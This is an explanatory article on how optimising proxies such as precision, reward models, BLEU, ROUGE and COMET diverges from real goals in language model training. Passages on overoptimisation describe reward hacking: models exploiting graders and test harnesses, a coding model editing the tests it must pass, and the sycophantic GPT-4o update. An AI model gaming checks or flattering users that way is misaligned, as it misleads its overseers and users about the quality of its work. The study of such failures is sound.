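# When optimising a metric diverges from the goal in language model training

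## Targets, proxies and how language models are trained

Training a language model means adjusting it to increase some computable number. That number stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, and it can rise while performance on the goal does not improve or gets worse. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on the hospital's own examples) to list the side effects mentioned in patients' records, and score it by the share of listed items that are correct. That share could rise from 75% to 95% only because the model now lists half as many items and includes just the obvious ones. A doctor relying on it would then miss more side effects than before.

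The target is what the hospital wants, a complete and accurate list. Measuring a target in full during training usually takes too much work; here, somebody would have to read every record. Training instead raises a proxy, a quantity that can be computed, which here is the share of correct items. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of proxies describes the same arrangement for chatbots. The company wants helpful and factually accurate answers, which people can judge only by checking carefully, so it trains a second model to predict their judgements and optimises answers for the predicted judgements. The post acknowledges that the human judgements can also miss what the company cares about, but does not address that problem.

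### Precision, recall and F-scores

Scoring the hospital's model takes three counts. A true positive (TP) is a listed item that really is in the record, a false positive (FP) is a listed item that is not, and a miss (FN, for false negative) is an item in the record that the model left out. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

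Precision is the share of the model's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct items in existence that the model outputs. F1 is their harmonic mean, which sits close to the lower of the two: with precision at 1.0 and recall at 0.1, F1 is 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. F-beta lets the developer tilt the balance:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

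A beta above 1 favours recall and a beta below 1 favours precision. Written out in counts, a miss weighs beta² times as much as a false positive, so under F2 one miss costs as much as four false positives. If the hospital's records contain 100 side effects, the invented case works out like this:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 80 | 40 |
| True positives | 60 | 38 |
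| False positives | 20 | 2 |
| Misses | 40 | 62 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| F2 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| F0.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The loss shows up in F1 and F2, but F0.5 rises slightly, so a combined score can miss the loss if it gives more weight to the measure the model has drifted towards.

### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into this problem before machine-learning researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had chosen. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), written for a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that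 a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he played this down as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Keith Hoskin extended Goodhart's law to measures of every kind in a 1996 book chapter on accountability. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whom McIntyre (2000) describes as following Hoskin, gave it the familiar wording in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People often attribute that sentence to Goodhart. Its use of "target" is also confusing, because it means the number that people must hit. In language-model training, that number is called the proxy, and the target is whatever the number was supposed to track.

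In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a decision-maker with a goal G, a function that gives every possible state of the world a value. The decision-maker cannot observe G well enough to act on it, so they act on a metric M instead, for instance by allowing only states where M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, from simple noise to deliberate gaming, and argue that the effect matters more when more optimisation power is applied to the metric. The effect is therefore important in language model training, which applies a great deal of optimisation power.

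### Four ways a number steers a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and generates text by sampling tokens according to those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, which changes these probabilities. Selection chooses among finished outputs or saved copies of the model without changing the weights.

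Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses a developer would like to see. At each position in the response, the training code takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The sum of these values is the cross-entropy loss, and each training step adjusts the weights to lower it. As Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*, part of a lecture course on training language models, the prompt's own tokens add nothing to the loss. The proxy is therefore how closely the model matches the demonstrations, token by token. A wrong dose and a clumsy synonym can add the same amount to the loss. If the people who wrote the hospital's demonstrations left out doubtful side effects, lowering the loss trains the model to leave them out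 too.

Preference training starts from comparisons instead. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such pairs a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, learns to score responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives its loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of pairwise contests:

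P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new responses without further annotation, and reinforcement learning can then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. The annotators' choices stand in for what users want, and the reward model stands in for the annotators. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

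Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs but skips the separate reward model. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model π_ref. In Lambert's notation, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)] )

The constant β is unrelated to the beta in F-beta. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and it replaces the reward model's score. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes *less* likely, provided the rejected one drops further. Some developers therefore add a term that, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, keeps the chosen response likely in absolute terms.

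Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration, only a function that returns a reward for whatever the model writes. That function can be a reward model, or it can be a program: a checker for maths answers, a suite of software tests, the precision of a list. A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, the function scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

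advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go. If two of eight maths answers pass the checker, each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. Lambert's course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the model becomes more like the answers marked as correct.

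An answer that wrongly passes the checker earns the same +1.73 as a sound one. With precision as the reward, a list of three certain items scores 1.0 and a list of thirty with three mistakes scores 0.9, so the update favours the short list. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A lone success among eight answers gets +2.65, which is useful when it is a real solution to a hard problem but harmful when it is a trick. Some researchers drop the division because it gives extra weight to questions the model gets almost entirely right or wrong, but Lambert points out that dropping it also weakens the signal from rare correct answers.

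Selection can apply the same pressure without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI found that best-of-64 sampling beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Developers also select among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a training run, and the score they use to choose becomes a proxy even if it was never part of the training loss. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 released a checkpoint with higher scores in maths, code and reasoning over ones that did best on chat benchmarks graded by an LLM judge (another language model).

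### How far training has moved the model

All four methods shift the probabilities of the model's outputs, and the usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model p and a starting model q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x) / q(x)]

with the sum running over every possible output x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Take a model that begins undecided between two answers, 50/50, and ends up at 90/10. It has moved 0.37 nats. Swapping p and q in the formula gives 0.51, so the direction has to be stated. Supervised fine-tuning, in fact, amounts to minimising a KL divergence that runs from the demonstrations to the model, while the usual check on reinforcement learning runs from the trained model to the reference.

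There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the training code samples responses from the trained model and averages the log-ratio of their probabilities under the two models. Developers often subtract a multiple of this estimate from the reward, so a gain in the proxy raises the total only if it exceeds the penalty for any added divergence between the models.

KL divergence also measures how much a model has been optimised against a proxy, which makes different methods roughly comparable. For best-of-n, it is about log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-4 therefore reaches about 0.6 nats and best-of-64 about 3.2, and OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 samples per question. Reinforcement learning can go that far or further. The comparison is only rough because best-of-n tends to achieve more than reinforcement learning at the same small KL divergence. KL divergence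 also doesn't show whether a model has improved, since a model that has moved 3 nats may be better or worse than before. Researchers therefore plot a more trusted score against it to find where further optimisation stops helping.

### Overfitting, overoptimisation and reward hacking

A model that looks good in training but disappoints in use may have overfitted, meaning that it has memorised its training examples and scores lower when the developer applies *the same measure* to new data. Overoptimisation is a different fault. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a model that improves on the proxy, and would do so on new data too, while the proxy diverges from the goal. Training has raised the proxy score past the point where performance on the goal stops improving or starts to fall.

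Overfitting and overoptimisation call for different checks. If the hospital's model had overfitted, its precision would be 95% on the training records and perhaps 70% on new ones, so testing it on new records would reveal the problem. An overoptimised model would have 95% precision on both, and testing it on more records would not reveal the problem unless somebody computed a different metric, such as recall.

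A well-known failure at OpenAI fits the second pattern. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version endorsed nearly anything users told it. OpenAI rolled the update back three days later. According to Lambert's lecture, which describes the company's post-mortem, training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward outweighed the primary ones. Offline benchmarks looked fine, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version to the old one. Those tests used new conversations, so overfitting is a poor explanation. Expert testers had said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

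Overfitting and overoptimisation are harder to separate when the proxy is a trained model, because a reward model can overfit its own comparisons and pass the resulting quirks on to the language model. Researchers at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against only one of them. Lambert reports that after roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Both reward models were supposed to measure the same preferences, so at least part of the gap must have come from differences in the comparisons they happened to be trained on. To that extent, the reward model had overfitted its data, and training the language model against it led to overoptimisation.

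Reward hacking is behaviour that gains the model proxy reward without serving the target. It requires no intention, since training strengthens whatever scored well. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that help nobody and strings of rare tokens that happen to score highly. Overoptimisation often happens through hacking, but each can occur without the other. Best-of-n sampling against a noisy score favours outputs that scored well by luck, so the target can stop improving without any hacking in the outputs. A coding model might learn to cheat on a few tests early in a run while its legitimate solutions are still improving, so that the average does not decline.

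Lambert considers rewards that a program can verify much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. But according to the lecture on overoptimisation, the problem today takes the form of reward hacking on tasks with verifiable rewards, where models exploit graders, test harnesses and tools. Both can be true if programs offer fewer ways to cheat than reward models do, but developers train against the programs much more heavily.

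## Choosing between precision, recall and F1 as the thing to optimise

Suppose a model has to find all 200 items of some kind in a set of documents. Before tuning, it outputs 250 items, of which 150 are right. After tuning, it outputs 100, of which 90 are right.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Items output | 250 | 100 |
| Correct items | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.45 |
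| F1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| F0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| F2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The tuned model scores much better than the untuned one on F0.5 and much worse on F2, even though both rows are computed from the same outputs and only beta differs. The two versions tie at a beta of about 0.79, so a developer who picks a smaller beta has in effect already picked the tuned model.

The reason is easier to see with F-beta written in counts. If the model outputs K items, TP of them are correct, and N correct items exist, then

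F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / (K + β² × N)

*How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. A larger beta puts more weight on N, which the model can't change, so K matters less and long lists lower the score only slightly.

### Two thresholds

Adding one more item to the list, with probability p of being right, raises TP by p on average, raises K by 1 and leaves N unchanged. Precision goes from TP / K to (TP + p) / (K + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than TP / K, the current precision. F1 goes from 2TP / (K + N) to 2(TP + p) / (K + 1 + N), which is higher only if p is greater than TP / (K + N), or half the current F1. For any beta, the item raises F-beta only if p is greater than the current F-beta / (1 + β²).

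For the tuned model, adding an item raises precision only if the item has more than a 90% chance of being right, but it raises F1 if that chance is above 30%. An item with a 60% chance would therefore lower precision and raise F1. Training on precision pushes the model to leave out everything between these two thresholds, even though it needs those items for a high F1.

The rule also holds for groups of items. If the tuned model's list is the old list with 150 items removed, 60 of those items (40%) were right. At the tuned model's scores, the threshold is 60% for F0.5, 30% for F1 and 10% for F2. Since 40% is below the threshold for F0.5 but above those for F1 and F2, removing the items raised F0.5 and lowered the other two scores.

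That 40% is an average, and some of the removed items were probably much more likely to be right than others. Suppose 75 of them had a 60% chance of being right and the other 75 had a 20% chance. Restoring only the first 75 gives a list of 175 items with 135 right, and an F1 of 0.72, which is higher than either version's. The threshold is then 0.36, so restoring the other 75 would lower F1, which means that by this measure the original model listed too many items and the tuned one lists too few.

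Optimising precision alone favours short lists. The least certain item on a list is usually less likely to be right than the average item, so removing it raises expected precision. Repeating this leaves only the most certain items, and nothing in the reward stops the list from shrinking below, say, 100 items. Optimising recall alone favours long lists, because adding an item can never lower recall. A developer who optimises either metric therefore needs some other way to keep the other from falling.

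Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the F1 rule for classifiers that score each candidate item and output those above a cut-off. They compared F1 with and without the items in a narrow band of scores. Including those items helps if their ratio of right to wrong is at least TP / (TP + FP + FN). If the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the items scored at 0.3 are right, this means outputting an item if its probability of being right is at least half the best F1 attainable. The best F1 can't exceed 1, so the cut-off can't exceed 0.5. Maximising F1 therefore never means withholding an item that is more likely right than wrong, while maximising precision often does.

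Optimising F1 has the odd consequence that whether an item belongs in the output depends on the other items in its batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. It should be included if it is the most probable item in its batch. But in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cut-off is 1/3, so it should be left out.

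Developers don't need calibrated probabilities to use this result. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a score ranks more probable items above less probable ones, some cut-off on that score reaches the best possible F-beta. Developers can search for that cut-off on labelled examples, without retraining. The gain can be large. In an experiment on artificial data in *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), the best attainable F1 was 67.5%. No classifier exceeded 58.0% with its default cut-off, but two reached the optimum once the researchers tuned it. Tuning the cut-off does not fix a bad ranking, so logistic regression, which could not represent the shape of the data, stayed at 56.5% or below.

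The search for a cut-off can also overfit. Lipton and colleagues consider scores that carry no information about a label that applies to a share b of the examples. With fewer than about (1 − b) / b² examples, a cut-off that assigns the label to almost none of them has a steady chance of looking best, because one correct example ranked at the top by luck is enough. If the label applies to 1% of examples, the search would need more than about 9,900 examples to avoid this problem.

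### How F1 can mislead

F1 penalises short lists more than precision does, but it can give a high score to a model that doesn't distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones. Let b be the base rate, the share of candidates that are correct. A model that outputs every candidate has a precision of b and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). That is 0.18 at a base rate of 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%.

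Lipton and colleagues proved that an uninformative classifier maximises expected F1 by outputting every candidate. The threshold rule leads to the same result. If a fraction b of candidates are correct, the classifier gives each one a probability of b. The threshold is half of 2b / (1 + b), which is b / (1 + b). This is always smaller than b, so every candidate clears the threshold, however rare correct items are.

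This matters little for an open-ended list, where the candidates include every phrase in a document and b is tiny, but it matters a lot for yes-or-no labels that are usually "yes". For example, researchers have used F1 to evaluate classifiers that sort tumours into benign and malignant. If 90% of the tumours are benign and "benign" counts as the positive class, a program that calls every tumour benign gets an F1 of 0.95. If "malignant" is the positive class, the same program scores zero. Reporting the output-everything score next to the model's would show that a program can score 0.95 without distinguishing between the tumours.

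The F1 formula has no term for true negatives, so swapping which class counts as positive changes the score. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) calls the F-measure unsuitable in most contexts. That seems fair for the tumour example but too strong for list-making tasks, where it doesn't matter how many irrelevant phrases the model leaves out.

The choice of how to average F1 can also reverse which model scores higher. Micro F1 pools the counts from all labels or documents and computes one score, while macro F1 computes a score for each label and averages them. A third version averages over documents. For example, one hospital record might contain 90 side effects and ten others one each. Model A finds all 90 in the long record and none in the short ones, while model B finds 45 in the long record and all ten in the short ones. Neither reports a false side effect. Micro F1 is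 0.95 for A and 0.71 for B, but F1 averaged over records is 0.09 for A and 0.97 for B.

Lipton and colleagues found a strange case of this in a system that tagged biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. When they set a separate cut-off for each tag to maximise macro F1, the system gave several very rare tags, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The model had little or no information about when "Platypus" applied, so assigning it very freely gave the highest F1 for that tag, which was still below 0.0005. That score is too low for practical use, but it made no visible difference to an average over thousands of tags.

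Maximising micro F1 produced no such oddities. However, if the model knows nothing about a rare tag, the best policy under micro F1 is never to output it. Performance on rare tags hardly affects the pooled score, so a developer who cares about these tags might not notice if the model stopped outputting them.

### Setting beta from costs

A developer can choose beta by comparing how much trouble each kind of mistake causes the people who use the output. A reviewer might take one minute to reject a false item, while a missed item might cause an hour of trouble later. If a miss causes r times as much trouble as a false item, the obvious choice is β² = r, because F-beta gives a miss β² times the weight of a false item.

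This choice favours long lists too much. When r = 1, a false item and a miss are equally bad, so the better model is the one that makes fewer mistakes. In the 200-item example, the untuned model makes 150 mistakes (100 false items and 50 misses) and the tuned model makes 120 (10 false items and 110 misses). Yet F1 is higher for the untuned model. Finding a missed item raises F1 in two ways, because it removes a miss and adds a correct item.

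Maximising F-beta can set the cut-off for outputting an item too low. If a miss is r times as bad as a false positive, outputting an item that has probability p of being correct avoids an expected loss of p × r and adds an expected loss of 1 − p. This lowers the total expected loss when p is greater than 1 / (1 + r). With β² = r, the cut-off that maximises F-beta is F / (1 + r), where F is the best F-beta attainable. The two cut-offs agree only if the model can reach a perfect score, and for a weak model the F-beta cut-off is far too low.

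A safer procedure goes like this:

1. Estimate r with the people who will use the output. A rough figure is enough if the ranking of the models doesn't change across the plausible range.
2. On labelled documents kept out of training, compute false items + r × misses for each model, and prefer the lowest total. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, cut its list at 1 / (1 + r).
3. If the training code or a benchmark requires an F-score, start with β² = r and find the best F-beta, F, that any cut-off reaches. Replace β² with F × (1 + r) − 1 and repeat until it settles. If the result is negative, the model is too weak for any beta to match the costs, and the total from step 2 is the only sound guide.

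In the example with r = 1, beta settles at about 0.69. The untuned model then scores 0.64, the tuned model 0.68 and the 175-item list 0.74. Their total mistakes, 150, 120 and 105 respectively, give the same order from worst to best.

Counting misses requires knowing N, so somebody has to find every correct item. This is probably one reason developers fall back on precision. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* considers an easier method, which is to count the correct items in a list twice as long as the one the model returns and use that count as N. In the example, a reviewer would check the tuned model's next 100 candidates and find about 50 more correct items. Estimated recall would be 0.64, which is higher than the true 0.45 but still low enough to show that the model leaves out many correct items.

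Researchers can disagree about whether a wrong correction is worse than a missed error. *CSRP* (2026) reports on a model that corrects Chinese text with a precision of 57.2% and a recall of 35.6%. A rival system has a precision of about 45.1% and a recall of 59.3%. These figures give the first model the higher F0.5, 51.0 to 47.4, and the rival the higher F1, 51.2 to 43.9. *CSRP* defends F0.5 by arguing that text by native speakers needs few edits, so a corrector should be cautious. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, argue instead that a corrector should find as many of native speakers' errors as possible and be cautious with learners, whom a wrong correction could mislead.

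### Changing the balance without training

Staruch and Graliński also showed how far precision can move without retraining the model. They used the repetition penalty, a standard setting in software that runs language models. It changes the logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) of every token that has already appeared in the prompt or the output, dividing positive logits by the penalty and multiplying negative ones by it. A value above 1 therefore discourages repetition. In grammar correction, the prompt contains the writer's text, so a value below 1 makes the model copy more of that text and change less.

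The experiments covered three open models, with and without fine-tuning, in English, German and Ukrainian. For fine-tuned models, choosing the penalty that gave the best F0.5 raised precision by up to 5.70 points, with the largest gain coming from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on Ukrainian. The F1 column below is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Penalty | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
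|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 82.0 | 32.5 | 62.9 | 46.5 |
| 0.95 | 79.9 | 37.3 | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| 1.00 (no penalty) | 74.2 | 41.9 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| 1.03 | 68.6 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
| 1.10 | 50.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 |

Changing the penalty from 1.00 (no penalty) to 0.95 lowered recall by 4.6 points and F1 by 2.7 points, but raised F0.5 by only 0.74. A developer watching only F0.5 would have seen almost no change, even though the model was behaving quite differently. Among the values tested, F1 was highest at 1.03, on the opposite side of 1.00.

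In all 27 combinations of model, setup and language, the best F0.5 came from a value below 1. Models without fine-tuning, which tended to over-correct, gained much more from the added caution, by up to 11.75 points of precision and 7.20 points of F0.5. The setting is crude, though. Extreme values can lower both precision and recall, and EuroLLM-22B, the largest of the three models, was much more sensitive to it than the others.

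These results suggest an easy check when training has raised precision. If the old model can match the new model's precision and recall with a different cut-off or decoding setting, training has only moved the model along an existing trade-off. A better model would have higher recall at the same precision.

### What happened when researchers optimised BLEU and ROUGE

Scores that measure overlap with a human-written reference pose a similar problem in translation and summarisation. BLEU, the traditional score for translation, measures precision, the share of a translation's short word sequences that also appear in the reference. Precision alone would favour brief, safe translations, so BLEU penalises translations that are too short. ROUGE is a similar set of scores for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in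 the same order.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), engineers trained models on example translations, then used reinforcement learning to raise BLEU. For English to French, the BLEU score of a combination of eight models rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, scoring on a scale from 0 to 6, gave the translations 4.46 before and 4.44 after. Human translations got 4.82, so there was still room to improve. The paper gives three possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish: the raters saw only 500 examples, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. Because human ratings barely changed as BLEU rose, the result is weaker evidence of divergence than a clear fall in ratings would have been.

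A year later, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reported a clear fall in human ratings. It compared three ways of training a model to summarise news articles: on example summaries, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and on a weighted sum of the two objectives. Five people rated each of 100 summaries per model from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

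| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken-off sentences. One summary of a motor race ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races.", followed by stray words and full stops. It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from the model trained on examples scored 41.58. When the researchers also tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

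Mixing the objectives lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.29 points but produced the best human ratings of the three. Training the model to predict example summaries word by word keeps its output close to ordinary prose, a quality ROUGE does not measure. The Google team had used a similar mixture for translation, which may be why its translations did not deteriorate in the same way.

Optimising BLEU can also raise human ratings, at least at some stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on BLEU brought small gains at best. An improved method scored 1.0 to 1.9 BLEU points higher than the ordinary one when translating four languages into English, and two professional annotators also rated its translations higher, a statistically significant difference.

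### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved to metrics that are themselves trained models, such as COMET, which learns to predict human ratings of translations. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year, and its 2025 round shows the effects once developers began optimising for these metrics.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but human evaluators placed it considerably below the top systems. When the organisers released the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they had already warned that the rankings might be biased towards systems that generate several translations and use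 a metric to choose among them, the same kind of selection as best-of-n sampling.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how well each metric matched human judgements of which of two systems was better. They then repeated the calculation using only systems whose developers had probably not tuned them on metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

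| Metric | Agreement, all systems | Agreement, systems probably not tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-QE | 0.681 | 0.747 |

With every system included, COMET-22 did worse than BLEU, a much older and simpler score. With the suspect systems removed, the two did equally well. BLEU's performance barely changed, probably because few developers still optimise for it. COMET-22 broke down in a similar way to the central banks' chosen measures of the money supply. Removing systems also changes which translations are scored, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Lavie and colleagues mention harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages as other possible reasons the old metrics did well, and they don't claim to have fully explained the result.

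As an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking whole systems but did worse than BLEU at ranking translations of the same passage, scoring 0.489 against BLEU's 0.543. A developer might reasonably use it to choose between two models, but reinforcement learning depends on ranking several answers to the same prompt.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Switching to a related metric may not be enough. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that using one metric to filter training data or choose among outputs also distorts scores on related metrics that nobody optimised directly. The metrics probably share some of the same errors, so a system that exploits one metric will partly exploit the others.

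WMT (2026) again relies on people to evaluate translation systems, and its separate competition for metrics ranks entries by how closely their scores follow human ones. Developers are also building evaluators with more detailed instructions. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, introduces TransRubric, which scores translations against a written rubric, and checks it against human scores from WMT's 2026 metrics task. On 651 translations between Chinese and English, TransRubric's repeated scores for the same translation varied far less than the scores of ten human annotators. That consistency makes small differences between models easier to detect, but a consistent evaluator can still score the same translation too highly every time.

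## Predicting how a proxy will fail

A developer can often work out before training how a proxy is likely to diverge from the target. The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish are a good place to start, because some only waste part of the optimisation while others make the model worse. Below, M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G is the target and X is the error.

### Four mechanisms

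Regressional failure comes from noise. In the simple model, X is normally distributed and independent of G, so an output with a very high M tends to have both a high G and an X that is high by chance. Annotators sometimes pick the worse response by mistake, so a reward model trained on their choices gives somewhat noisy scores, and the top-scoring response out of 64 is usually a little worse than its score would indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental effect because no inexact metric can avoid it.

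Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. In the simple model, G = M + x up to some score a, and G = M + y above it. Suppose that annotators usually preferred longer answers, but no answer they compared ran past 800 words. A reward model could learn that longer is better, which would work well in that range but badly for the 5,000-word answers that reinforcement learning might then produce. In this case, the reward model is too simple and was fitted to limited data. In other cases, the process itself changes at some point. For example, if a grader cuts off its input after 4,000 tokens, nothing the model writes after that can affect the score.

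Causal failure happens when a proxy and its target are correlated, but optimising the proxy bypasses the reason for the correlation. In one simple case, a shared cause raises both. For example, careful writers check their facts and also cite sources, so answers with citations tend to be more accurate. Rewarding citations trains a model to add them, whether or not it checks its facts. Manheim and Garrabrant call this direct intervention metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades.

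Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. The best-known version is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In the simple model, an incentive adds the metric to the agent's existing goal, and the agent looks for a way to raise the metric that the person offering the incentive overlooked. Developers are agents in this sense when they tune translation systems on the metrics that will be used to rank those systems.

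The failure is harder to classify when a coding model edits the tests it has to pass. It is causal if training merely reinforced an edit that happened to score well, and adversarial if the model pursues the score as a goal. Locking the test files prevents these edits in both cases, but a model that pursues the score will keep looking for other ways to raise it.

### What noise does on its own

If G and X are independent, normal and centred on zero, the expected target for an output with score m is

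E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

For normal variables, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line with slope cov(G, M) / var(M). Because the error is independent of the target, cov(G, M) equals var(G). If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.5, the slope is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. An output that scores 3 therefore has an expected target value of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6. Best-of-4 sampling would give an average score of about 1.15 and an average target value of 0.92. Best-of-64 would give about 2.6 and 2.1.

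The factor shrinks as the noise grows (it is 0.2 at an error standard deviation of 2), but it stays positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected target. The developer gets less than the scores indicate, as also happens when choosing the best-scoring of several checkpoints, but optimising harder does no harm. If a trusted measure of the target falls during training, this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

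If the target and error are jointly normal, correlation between them changes this result little. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that they are independent. If a is the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the slope becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). The numerator is the covariance between the proxy M and the target, and the denominator is the variance of M. The slope is therefore negative only if c is below −a, which means the proxy was already negatively correlated with the target before any optimisation. A developer could notice this from a modest sample.

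A proxy that works well at first can become harmful only if its relationship with the target changes as scores rise. This can happen because rare, very large errors dominate the top scores, or because the size of the errors depends on the target.

### Errors with heavy tails

An error has a heavy tail if the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The table compares two proxies for a normally distributed target with a standard deviation of 1. The first has independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is exact for 99% of outputs. On the remaining 1%, chosen at random, it adds a heavy-tailed error of at least 1, which exceeds x with probability 1/x². For each proxy, the table shows the average target value among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold.

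| Threshold | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 4.96 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 8.10 | 0.21 |

The heavy-tailed proxy does better at first, so a developer who tested both proxies with light selection would probably prefer it. As the threshold rises, excellent outputs become rare much faster than large errors do. At a threshold of 3, more than half of the selected outputs are there because of an error, and at 4 the share is 96%.

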